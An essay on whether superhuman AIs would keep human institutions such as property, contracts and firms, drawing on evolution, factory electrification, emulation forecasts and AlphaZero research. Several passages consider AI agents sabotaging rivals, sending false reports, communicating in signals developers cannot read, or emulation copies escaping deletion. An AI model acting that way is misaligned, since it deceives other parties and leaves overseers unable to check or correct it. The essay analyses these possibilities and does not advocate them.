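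In Yudkowsky's telling, the adults evolved to keep numbers down by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of by breeding less. Cannibalism may not be the whole explanation. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, notes that Wade didn't examine the genetic basis of the differences in population size, and thinks several kinds of genetic effect, including interactions between individuals, probably contributed.

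Yudkowsky concludes that different processes search through possible solutions in different orders. Members of a tribe facing a shortage might agree to have one child per couple, but it wouldn't occur to them to have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat each other's daughters. He describes the brain as a search process that saves time by going straight to options its owner is likely to approve of, without formulating most of the others. Natural selection favours whatever makes a gene more common in the next generation, whether or not people would approve of it, and Yudkowsky supposes that mutations for cannibalism and for restraint are about equally simple. So a solution that people would never think of may be one of the first that another process finds.

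Yudkowsky also thinks the biologists started with a picture of nature in harmony and then looked for reasons why natural selection would produce it. People who start with courts and contracts and then look for reasons why AIs would want them may be making the same mistake. That is only a reason to check their arguments carefully, because, as Yudkowsky points out, an answer can be correct even if it came from a bad source.

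Selection on groups has also produced results that people would like. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, an advocate's defence of the theory, describes how William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried two ways of breeding caged hens to lay more eggs. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because the best layers had succeeded by suppressing their cage-mates. After six generations the hens were plucking and killing each other. When he bred from every hen in the most productive cages, production rose by 160 percent in six generations and the birds were peaceful.

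Muir's results support part of Yudkowsky's lesson, since breeding from the best individual hens is the obvious plan and it failed badly. But they also show that selection without any sympathy for hens can produce peaceful coexistence when this improves the measured result. Eating the young helped Wade's beetles meet his criterion of few adults, whereas attacks within a cage lowered Muir's egg count. Together, these results suggest that the behaviour of AIs depends greatly on what their training measures. Systems might learn to sabotage each other if they are rewarded for their own scores, but not if they are rewarded for a joint result.

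### Empathy as a shortcut

Yudkowsky and Soares explain empathy as another case where evolution happened to solve a useful problem in a particular way. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, starts with someone who winces at seeing a person drop a rock on their toe. They guess that early humans needed to predict who would help them and who would betray them. Other people's brains were too complicated to understand from scratch, but each person could use their own similar brain as a model, in effect by pretending to be someone else. Pretending also affected their own feelings, so imagining another person's pain was a little painful.

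In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky distinguishes empathy, which is predicting another mind with one's own brain, from sympathy, which is hurting when the other person hurts or smiling when they smile. He suggests that sympathy may have begun with a mother's love for her children. Natural selection could in theory have produced an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, but that would have required some definition of wanting, whereas the machinery for mirroring others already existed. Sympathy was also useful between allies, because a person who shares a friend's pleasures will find many ways to help, not just one, as with vampire bats' specific urge to bring food.

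An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it can use to simulate what another person feels. It has no toes and no pain signals, so it has to learn about stubbed toes as facts about a different kind of creature. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could run a separate model of another mind and keep the results apart from its own state, so that it would predict the other's pain without reacting as if the pain were its own.

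This is a guess about prehistory, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the real story is probably more complicated. The researcher Beren Millidge proposed in 2023 that empathy arises by default in brains like ours. A brain receives only a few simple reward signals and has to learn to predict reward in many new situations. If it represents "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" in similar ways, the good feeling it has learned to expect from the first may carry over to the second. If Millidge is right, a machine that learned to predict reward in a similar way might acquire some empathy without anyone intending it.

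Steven Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He thinks lasting sympathy needs a specific mechanism that evolution supplied, since ordinary learning would otherwise remove it. A child who likes tofu may have good feelings about feta on first seeing it, he says, but these stop mattering at the first bite. Similarly, eating tofu satisfies a person's hunger and watching a friend eat it doesn't, so a competent learner soon separates the two cases. Byrnes accepts that a young child may briefly confuse them.

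A commenter suggested that the right environment might be enough, because young animals that depend on others could learn that the others' wellbeing predicts their own. Byrnes replied that people drop the lessons of childhood when their circumstances change. For example, it was illegal and taboo for him to drive as a child, but he began driving without hesitation when he was old enough.

Byrnes's objection also counts against explaining the wince by leakage alone, because learning would gradually stop the leak. His view makes human-style sympathy in machines look even less likely, unless developers identify the evolved mechanism and build something like it.

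The argument about toes is weaker when AIs deal with each other. Two copies of the same system would be far more alike than any two people, so each could use itself to model the other accurately with little computation. That would give them empathy in Yudkowsky's sense. It would lead to sympathy only if each copy also counted the other's loss as its own, which copies working for rival owners might not do.

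### How varied powerful minds are likely to be

Yudkowsky and Soares make the more general argument behind these examples. They say that a mind can be extremely effective in an enormous number of ways, so an AI is very unlikely to become effective by the path human brains followed. Critics object both to using evolution as a guide and to reasoning from the number of possibilities.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who at the time put the risk of AI doom at around 5 percent, makes both objections in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that evolution could shape only people's learning processes and reward circuits, and had no direct influence on what they came to value. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have learned to aim at it. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing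 only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score, acts directly on the system's values and thinking. The system will presumably also have a concept of human values during training.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope adds that the learners evolution produced all soon died, and that people eventually found a clumsy way around this. Developers don't have this problem because they use most of their compute to train one large model.

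If Pope is right, developers could give machines social motives more directly than evolution gave them to people. But his objection is weaker against the beetle experiment, in which Wade also selected directly for what he measured and got a method he hadn't specified. Pope's advice for preventing bad behaviour is not to reward it, which he admits isn't easy. Trainers would have to recognise the behaviour as bad, which is hard if no person would have thought of it.

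Pope says that the size of the space of possible minds is weak evidence about which minds people are likely to build. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet readers don't expect gibberish when they open a book. Real-world data usually cluster in a tiny part of the space they could occupy, and Pope expects the same of powerful minds. His main example is that brains and leading AI systems learn in broadly similar ways. Both mostly learn to predict their input, and a relatively small amount of reward directs what they do. He says the AI researchers were mostly looking for whatever handled language well, rather than trying to copy the brain.

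Pope also cites two experiments. In one, researchers stitched together parts of models from separate training runs. In the other, they trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. He takes both to show that similar training produces similar internal representations. He acknowledges that ordinary training, which adjusts every number, is much less restrictive.

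These results are better evidence about how models represent the world than about their goals or how they treat each other, since two models can represent the world the same way and pursue different goals. Pope also wrote when training relied less on reward than it does now. He limits his claim to minds that people could build in the near future, so it may not apply to systems that later redesign themselves.

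The strength of a counting argument also depends on how specifically the outcome is defined. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a robot arm needs no skin or blood, and that a submarine moves through water without swimming. Yet robot arms usually have joints, and submarines are streamlined like fish. An engineer could have predicted both features from the task. Human guilt, with its particular triggers and sensations, is a very specific outcome, and there are surely many other ways to make an agent reliable. Some means of ensuring that cheating leaves the cheater worse off is a much broader outcome. The counting argument is therefore convincing about the details of human practices but much weaker about their general form.

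One could also object that the prediction that a superhuman AI will be different comes from imagination too. The calculating mind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe comes from decision theory, which people invented, and it could be as much a product of human habits of thought as an AI with human-style courts. They can reply that far more of the possible outcomes differ from us than resemble us. They also present their emotionless planner only as a second example alongside the human one, and expect a real superintelligence to differ from both in ways that are hard to predict. This is a fair defence of the claim that human motives are unlikely. But if the differences are hard to predict, it is also hard to be confident that none of the results will look like property or law.

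### What the environment rewards

One way to rely less on imagination is to ask when a capacity is useful, as the writer Gwern does in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He argues that a system trained by reward will learn a capacity if it helps to earn reward and otherwise won't. Curiosity, for example, is useful only in a world that is unpredictable enough to be worth exploring but stable enough that some of what the agent learns stays useful. The agent must also be able to remember what it finds, act on it, and live long enough for the benefit to make up for the effort of finding it.

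Gwern mostly uses this principle to show how much machines could do without, although it might seem to favour the survival of human social strategies, because an environment that rewards kept promises should produce agents that keep them. A kitten needs at least half a year to become a competent hunter, and it has to learn through play because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into its skull. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adjust to its new body within minutes.

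Gwern also describes how a group could explore even though none of its members is curious. Each robot adopts one hypothesis about the world and acts on it without wavering until it succeeds or is destroyed. The shared model then learns from the result. In the treasure example, a thousand robots might each dig where their own hypothesis pointed, and together they would explore the ground efficiently. This is an example of the third way of doing the work that Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for, and it is a social arrangement that people would find very hard to copy.

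Many human social practices, such as teaching, apprenticeship, asking for references and gossip, also exist because knowledge is hard to pass from one person to another. Gwern's robots could share raw experience across the whole fleet, so they would need little of this among themselves. But they can pool everything only because they have no reason to mislead each other. Robots with different owners or aims might hide what they had found, or send competitors to the wrong field with false reports. Sharing experience also doesn't settle who gets the treasure. Gwern's method therefore suggests that machines would give up practices that make up for ignorance, such as teaching, sooner than those that deal with conflicting interests, such as ownership and penalties for cheating.

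## The view that machines would copy first and redesign later

On the third view, machines that had learned from people and had to live among them would begin by taking over human roles, whatever they might have invented from scratch. Gwern's robots could do without teaching because they share a trained network, but one that took a job in a human workshop would have to fit in with the existing foremen, apprentices and rules about who may use which tools. The machines would leave an arrangement when the gain from a new one outweighed the trouble of switching.

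Suppose a firm would gain 2 a year by reorganising, and each year's gain counts for 0.9 of the one before. The gains are worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. If reorganising costs 30, the firm keeps its old arrangement even though the new one works better. But if the old equipment has worn out and replacing it like for like would cost 25, the new arrangement costs only 5 more, so the firm should switch. A newly founded firm is in much the same position, since it has nothing to throw away. A firm may also do better by waiting. If switching costs 15 this year, the firm gains 5 by switching now, but if the cost will fall to 8 next year, waiting is worth 0.9 × (20 − 8) = 10.8.

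Without a condition like this, the view would be hard to test, because its supporters could assign every humanlike habit to the first stage and every strange one to the second. With the condition, they must predict that machines will depart from human practice first where the gain is large and the change is easy, such as inside a firm staffed entirely by software, and last where many other parties would also have to change, as with contract law.

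### How factories changed to electric power

The electrification of factories went through both stages. David (1990) used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. By 1900 engineers could foresee how electricity would transform factories. Yet in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the capacity that drove American factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

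*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that the motors replaced. A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and when a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

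The first factories to use electric drive replaced only the engine and kept the shafts, whose problems manufacturers already knew. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found the motors in the basement, near the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. A few older plants still worked this way in the 1960s.

Some manufacturers went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. In General Electric's works at Schenectady, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. A factory with group drive could stop one shop while the others ran, and typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the product's cost, so the saving lowered that cost by less than 1 percent.

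The bigger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand. But owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and use the empty space overhead for cranes. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Firms that had chosen electricity may have been inclined to praise it, but the reported gain is many times the saving on fuel. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

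David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electricity in factories largely to old plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Their owners were like the firm that would pay 30 for a gain of 20. Electricity from the utilities then became much cheaper after about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. For some three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation, so new factory layouts can't account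 for the whole surge.

Owners also needed people who knew how to build the new kind of factory. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that the details had to be worked out for many industries and places, which gradually produced a body of experienced architects and engineers. Something similar happened with computers. Tim Harford's BBC article *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that many companies gained little from buying computers while others gained a great deal. The difference was whether a company was willing to reorganise, often by decentralising, outsourcing or offering customers more choice.

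AIs would have fewer reasons to delay a redesign. A firm made of software has no building to reconstruct, and once one AI had learned to design a better organisation, it could be copied to provide as many experienced designers as anyone could pay to run. The delay might therefore be much shorter than 40 years. But AIs would still depend on customers, suppliers and courts for as long as people ran these, and a firm can't redesign them on its own the way an owner could rebuild a factory.

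The comparison also fails because electric motors had no aims, and the people who rearranged the factories wanted the same thing before and after. They changed their methods and some of their relations with workers, who stayed longer and had to meet higher standards to be hired. But the new factories still had owners, paid wages and sold their goods for profit. Electrification is good evidence that people use a new technology in an old way until redesign becomes profitable, but much weaker evidence that redesign would extend to property or contracts, or that machines with their own aims would also copy first and redesign later.

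### Which parts of a firm depend on human limits

Predicting what AIs would redesign requires identifying the parts of an organisation that exist only because its workers were human. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, tries to do this for a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do almost anything a human can. He wrote it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and says he is only 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

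He begins with skilled workers, whom a human firm has to find and train because it can't copy its best engineer. An AI firm could train one excellent engineer at great expense and then copy it, including its judgement and unwritten knowledge, for the price of the computing power. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Suppose training costs 1,000 and running each copy costs 1. A firm running one copy pays 1,001 for its engineer, while a firm running 10,000 pays 1.1 for each. Much of a company's recruitment, apprenticeship and effort to keep staff would then be unnecessary.

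Management is also a response to human limits. If every manager can supervise ten people, a company with 200,000 workers needs about 22,000 managers in five layers below the chief executive. If each manager passes on an important fact correctly nine times out of ten, a worker's discovery reaches the top intact only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If a manager could supervise 1,000 workers, the company would need 200 managers in one layer, and the figure would be 90 percent. Patel imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers. They would review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation. A central AI would send out specialised copies and absorb what they had learned. (Merging their goals would be a further step.)

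Patel expects almost no miscommunication in such a firm, because models could pass each other their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words. But he gives a reason for doubt in a footnote, which is that having to fit a thought into a short message can force the sender to work out what matters. AI firms might therefore keep that limit on purpose, in which case they would still use something like the written summary, though perhaps not in any human language.

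Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when somebody hires another person to act for them and the two want different things. For example, salesmen exaggerate their prospects, and managers build up their own departments. Patel thinks copies that share a single aim would not do this. That seems plausible, but copying a mind doesn't guarantee a shared aim. A firm might tell one copy to cut the cost of parts and another to improve quality, then judge each by its own results. The two copies would have reason to quarrel over suppliers, much as human departments do.

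The other problems of a firm would remain however loyal its agents were. Suppose the cloth dealer from the first section employs a hundred perfectly loyal copies of the same buyer, each at a different fair, and has one cart to send. Each copy knows that day's prices only at its own fair, so the firm still has to gather this information and decide which copy gets the cart. In a human firm, the dealer might make the buyers bid for the cart out of their own budgets, because a buyer who only had to ask would always say that his fair was the best. Loyal copies could just report what they saw. They wouldn't need internal prices to discourage exaggeration, only to compare uses of something scarce, and they might keep using them if comparing a hundred reports took a lot of computing power.

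Patel thinks markets between firms would survive because even a very intelligent planner needs an outside measure of success. A company's departments might all meet their targets while producing cloth that nobody wanted, and only its losses would reveal the mistake. He takes this argument from Gwern, who describes profit and loss as a slow but unbiased check on planning inside a firm. Gwern also argued that excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over the economy because they are made of people, who can't be copied. AI firms could reproduce, and successful ones might spread quickly with small variations, so competition would select among forms of organisation as well as products.

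It is less clear whether the firms would become larger. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to save on transaction costs, such as those of finding workers and negotiating with them every day. Patel infers that firms will grow because AIs would make internal coordination much cheaper. But in Coase's theory, the size of firms also depends on the cost of dealing with outsiders, which AIs might also reduce and which Patel's argument mostly leaves out. If coordinating a job costs 5 inside the firm and 8 through the market, the firm does it itself. If AI reduces these costs to 1 and 0.5, the firm should buy it from somebody else, even though its internal cost has fallen by 80 percent.

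Auditing is one human arrangement that might become more important. Patel expects the principal-agent problem between an automated company and its shareholders to get worse, because the AIs running the company would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. The firm might have little internal use for auditors, and its AIs could stop supervising one another, but its shareholders would badly need auditors and could insist on more supervision.

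### Clans of copies

Patel's AIs descend from language models, so their organisation might differ from ours because they think differently or because they can be copied. Two older forecasts separate these causes because they concern emulations, software models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to do those people's work. An emulation would begin with a human's memories and feelings, so if emulations organised themselves in new ways, the cause would be their circumstances, above all how easily they can be copied, rather than an alien psychology.

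Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Their main advantage is that they can copy and delete members freely. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so a firm could save an emulation in that state, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the most successful. Superorganisms could use these methods because their members would agree to be replaced, while emulations that wanted to go on living would try to escape.

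In Shulman's account, the group would secure loyalty in a similar way. It could test copies exhaustively, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly. Copies with different experiences might come to want different things, so each would work for a limited time before a fresh copy of the original replaced it. The group would have little need for contracts to hold its members together. It could also profit from an improved worker without relying on patents, because its members would not make more copies than suited the group.

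Some people already hold views that might make them willing to accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, knowing that another copy would take up their projects. Even someone who cared only about their own future selves would have a reason to encourage loyalty between copies. If they were about to become two copies and cared about both equally, they would want the copies to care about each other.

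Selection could then bring about the redesign without anyone choosing it, even if each emulation kept the habits it started with. Copying would drive wages down until they barely covered the cost of running an emulation. If hardware rents for 1 a day and an ordinary emulation earns 1 a day, a superorganism that produces 1.2 on the same hardware can outbid it. Once the rent rises above 1, the ordinary emulation can no longer pay for its hardware. Governments might forbid superorganisms, but Shulman thinks a country that allowed them could gain an overwhelming economic and military lead.

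He also considers a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who cared about their own survival would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could run its lost members again on new hardware, so it would have much less reason to hold back. Peace between groups often depends on what their members are afraid to lose, and copying could weaken that fear even if the groups' other aims stayed the same.

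In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) starts with the same technology but predicts a more familiar world. His "ems" form clans, each made up of all the copies of one original human, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Ems trust their clan more than people trust their families or identical twins, so the clan borrows money, takes legal responsibility and negotiates over work. Copies that retire or end within the day do most of the work. But ems still have firms, cities, law and property, and members of different clans work together in firms.

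Some institutions would need more repair than others. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, because a candidate could copy a supporter a million times before an election. He considers it more feasible to weight votes by the speed at which an em runs, though this would require intrusive monitoring. Law would become easier in some ways, because a court could consult archived copies to establish what somebody knew or intended. Hanson also expects ems to make greater use of devices that economists have already invented but people seldom use, such as prediction markets, in which traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast.

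Firms and markets persist in this picture partly because Hanson applies standard economics to a world of cheap emulations and usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that brains are too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise emulated minds beyond a limited set of tweaks. That assumption keeps ems human, but it may not hold for AIs that understand and alter their own workings.

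Hanson disputes Shulman's conclusion in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that property, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the gains Shulman describes. Before making a short-lived copy, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. If such contracts worked, ordinary emulations could also produce the 1.2 that seemed to require a superorganism. Members of a superorganism would still need property rights against theft by copies of other people. Hanson thinks that once those rights existed, extending them to dealings within the group would cost little compared with keeping everyone's values the same.

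He doubts that shared values would be easy to maintain, because parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances and their values may drift as they do. Shulman's remedy, constantly replacing workers with copies of a single original, would limit specialisation. For example, a generalist might score 8 at both buying and selling, while one specialist scores 10 at buying and 5 at selling, and another the reverse. The generalist has the best average, so a group that allows only one original will copy the generalist and get 16 from two workers. A firm that employs both specialists gets 20. There may be no easy way to merge the specialists into one mind with both skills.

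In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson supports this with history. Farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members had strong reasons to help each other. Industrial economies had to suppress clans, giving up some cooperation for flexibility, because clans discouraged people from moving to new jobs and dealing fairly with outsiders. He expects emulation firms to be similarly wary of copy clans, since a manager might favour a copy of itself over a better worker from another clan.

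Hanson argues persuasively that a technique for cooperating doesn't win just because it makes cooperation stronger. His argument about contracts again depends on enforcement, here against a copy that changes its mind an hour before its agreed end. He replies that some selection for emulations who accept such deals peacefully would be enough, and that this is much less than complete devotion to a superorganism. Property and contracts can support most cooperation if enforcement takes few resources, but if it takes many, groups that don't need it have the advantage that Shulman describes.

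Neither forecast applies directly to other AIs. Hanson expected emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, which no longer looks likely. An AI with no wish to survive wouldn't need a philosophy of personal identity or a contract to accept deletion after an hour's work. That removes one obstacle to Shulman's superorganisms, but Hanson's objections about drift and specialisation would still apply to minds that learn different things in different places.

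### Present teams of AI agents

Developers already put several AI agents to work on one problem, and these teams offer a small test of whether machines keep human forms of organisation. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a system called Economy of Minds, in which groups of agents work together under market-like rules on tasks in mathematics, finance, scientific research, hardware design and the coordination of computing systems. Over time the agents develop specialised roles. The institute sees the work as support for the idea that AI systems could become more capable through better coordination rules as well as stronger individual models.

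The system fits the intermediate view fairly well, because the researchers supplied the market, a human institution, and the specialisation developed as the agents worked. But Barnett would also expect a division of labour within a market, and Hanson predicts one for emulations. The evidence would favour a later redesign only if the agents found something better than the market rules and replaced them.

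A fair test of whether a team outperforms a single agent must also give the single agent as many attempts as the team, or the same total computing power. Suppose one agent solves a certain kind of problem half the time. Five agents working without communicating will produce at least one correct answer about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), provided that their mistakes are independent and somebody can recognise the right answer. This could look like a benefit of teamwork, but it comes only from making five attempts. If the team still does better than a single agent given the same resources, its organisation has probably contributed something. Comparing it with a team that has the same agents and computing power but different rules would show whether human-style roles or prices were responsible.

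Even a well-controlled result would mostly show which designs work for present models. People choose the agents, write the rules and decide what counts as success, and they have their own reasons to prefer familiar roles. If one agent writes a program and another tests it, a person who finds a fault can see where to look. A team whose members exchanged unreadable internal signals might work faster, but its developers would lose much of their ability to check it. That loss is one reason not to switch, so they might keep the human arrangement long after the agents could do better without it.

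A more direct experiment would give several teams of agents a manager, workers and a fixed computing budget, then let each team use part of that budget to alter or abolish the roles. If the intermediate view is right, teams should change more when reorganising takes less computing power or when they have more work left. Teams that began with different arrangements should also become more alike as reorganising takes less computing power. If teams kept the manager even when removing it took no computing power and improved their results, habits learned from people would be a better explanation than the computing power needed to switch.

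## What game-playing and planning systems show

Board games are a good place to check how much machines still use human methods once they outperform people. Programs overtook the best human players years ago, and researchers can compare their play with centuries of recorded human games and written advice.

### Deep Blue and Stockfish

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, while a human player examines far fewer and relies on experience to know which ones matter. It had no desire for the title and felt no nerves. In *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, a page in their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue as an example of a machine that does a human job without human thoughts. They expect AIs to steer the wider world by similarly nonhuman means.

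But a search has to stop somewhere, usually before either side has won, and the program then needs a formula to judge the position it has reached. Programmers took the formula from human chess knowledge. In version 8 of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, the formula scores material (the pieces each side has left), king safety, piece mobility, threats, space and other features (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*). Suppose a knight counts 3 and a rook 5. If a program can capture a knight but would then lose a rook two moves later, the capture scores −2 and the program searches for a better move.

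Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 replaced human intuition about which moves to consider but kept many human ideas about what makes a position good. They show that a machine can win without human motives, but not whether it would arrive at those human ideas on its own, because people wrote the ideas into the programs.

### Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Deep Blue's method works badly in Go because each turn offers many more moves than in chess, and nobody had a good formula for judging positions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks instead. One network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then departed from them as it improved through self-play, meaning games against copies of itself.

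In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its 37th move in the second game was one that strong players would hardly have considered. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) says the move completely surprised both Lee and the commentators. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. This estimate came from the part of the program trained on human games, so the move departed from human habits even though AlphaGo had a good model of them.

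One brilliant move is weak evidence, and AlphaGo's training had started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and was given only the rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training loop. A network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations for each move, and usually finds stronger moves than the network had proposed. The network is then trained to predict the search's moves and the game's actual winner, so the next search starts from better estimates.

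After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. In that time it discovered five joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals learn. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours the sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner the opponent has claimed. Professionals often play this sequence too. Later it favoured a variation that professionals hadn't known.

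DeepMind (2017) presented this as thousands of years of human knowledge accumulated in a few days, along with new discoveries. The claim about human knowledge slightly overstates what the five joseki show, because their dates mark only when each sequence first occurred, and a short sequence could turn up by chance in 4.9 million games. The popularity of the 3-3 invasion is better evidence that the program had found the same solution as people, because by then it was choosing that sequence more than any other.

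AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon understand ladders, which are diagonal chases that can run across the whole board, but the program understood them only late in training. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains that a person sees the repeating pattern and extends it to the far side of the board, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to learn by trying moves semi-randomly. This fits Yudkowsky's point about the flour beetles, that different processes search through solutions in different orders, although AlphaGo Zero did eventually learn ladders.

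To test whether human examples would have helped, Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. The researchers inferred that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different strategy. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic method but also drew on human games and hand-chosen features. The extra size and training may account for some of that margin, but the human examples weren't necessary and may have made Master weaker.

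### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same approach for Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind (2018) reported that in chess it discovered familiar human themes for itself, including openings, king safety and pawn structure. By contrast, ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* quotes a shogi enthusiast who thought AlphaZero had thrown out every known opening and every principle of king safety. In some shogi games, AlphaZero moved its king towards the middle of the board, then back to the corner, and won.

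Such impressions depend on what the observer happens to notice, so McGrath and colleagues looked inside the chess network. They took the concepts in Stockfish's formula, added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins, and calculated the value of each concept in positions from human games. They then tried to predict each value from a simple weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of AlphaZero's network. If the predictions are accurate on held-back positions, the layer contains information about the concept in an accessible form. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

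Researchers could recover Stockfish's overall judgement of a position from AlphaZero's network with a score above 0.75 from the tenth of its 20 layers onwards, after 64,000 of the million training steps. They could also recover many other human concepts. AlphaZero had never seen a human game in training, yet the values it gave the pieces settled close to those in beginners' books. It learned about material first and about king safety and mobility later, much as people do. Some human concepts could barely be recovered, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

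Probing finds correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. A network could track something that usually accompanies king safety without using king safety to choose its moves. A probe for a human concept can also show only whether that concept is present, so it would miss any idea that people have no name for, however important that idea was to AlphaZero's play.

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's openings with five centuries of human ones. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, nearly everybody playing White began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. The variety of first moves, measured as entropy, was 0.33 bits, about the same as choosing evenly among 1.3 moves (2^0.33). By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves. AlphaZero's first moves instead became less varied during training. It began by giving equal weight to all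 20 legal moves (4.32 bits), then discarded those that lost, and after a million steps its variety was equivalent to seven or eight moves.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero also sometimes produced different choices of move. In the Ruy Lopez, an old and popular opening, Black can answer White's third move with a small pawn move or with a knight move called the Berlin defence. McGrath and colleagues trained the system four times, changing only the random starting point. Two runs gave the pawn move more than 85 percent of the probability, and the other two gave the Berlin about 90 percent. Human experts long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, made it fashionable. The two moves are now considered about equally good. When a problem has several equally good solutions, even identical learners may acquire different habits,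 so a machine's departure from human practice needn't mean that it has found anything better.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that people lack. They identified patterns behind its plans and kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then turned each pattern into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's chosen move as the right answer.

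Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, each solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. Three players faced 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth faced 16. They gained five, three, two and one correct answers, which raised their combined score from 13 to 24 out of 52. The second set may have been easier for some of them, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles to show how much of the gain came from practice alone. The result is encouraging evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it gives only weak evidence of how many they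 can learn.

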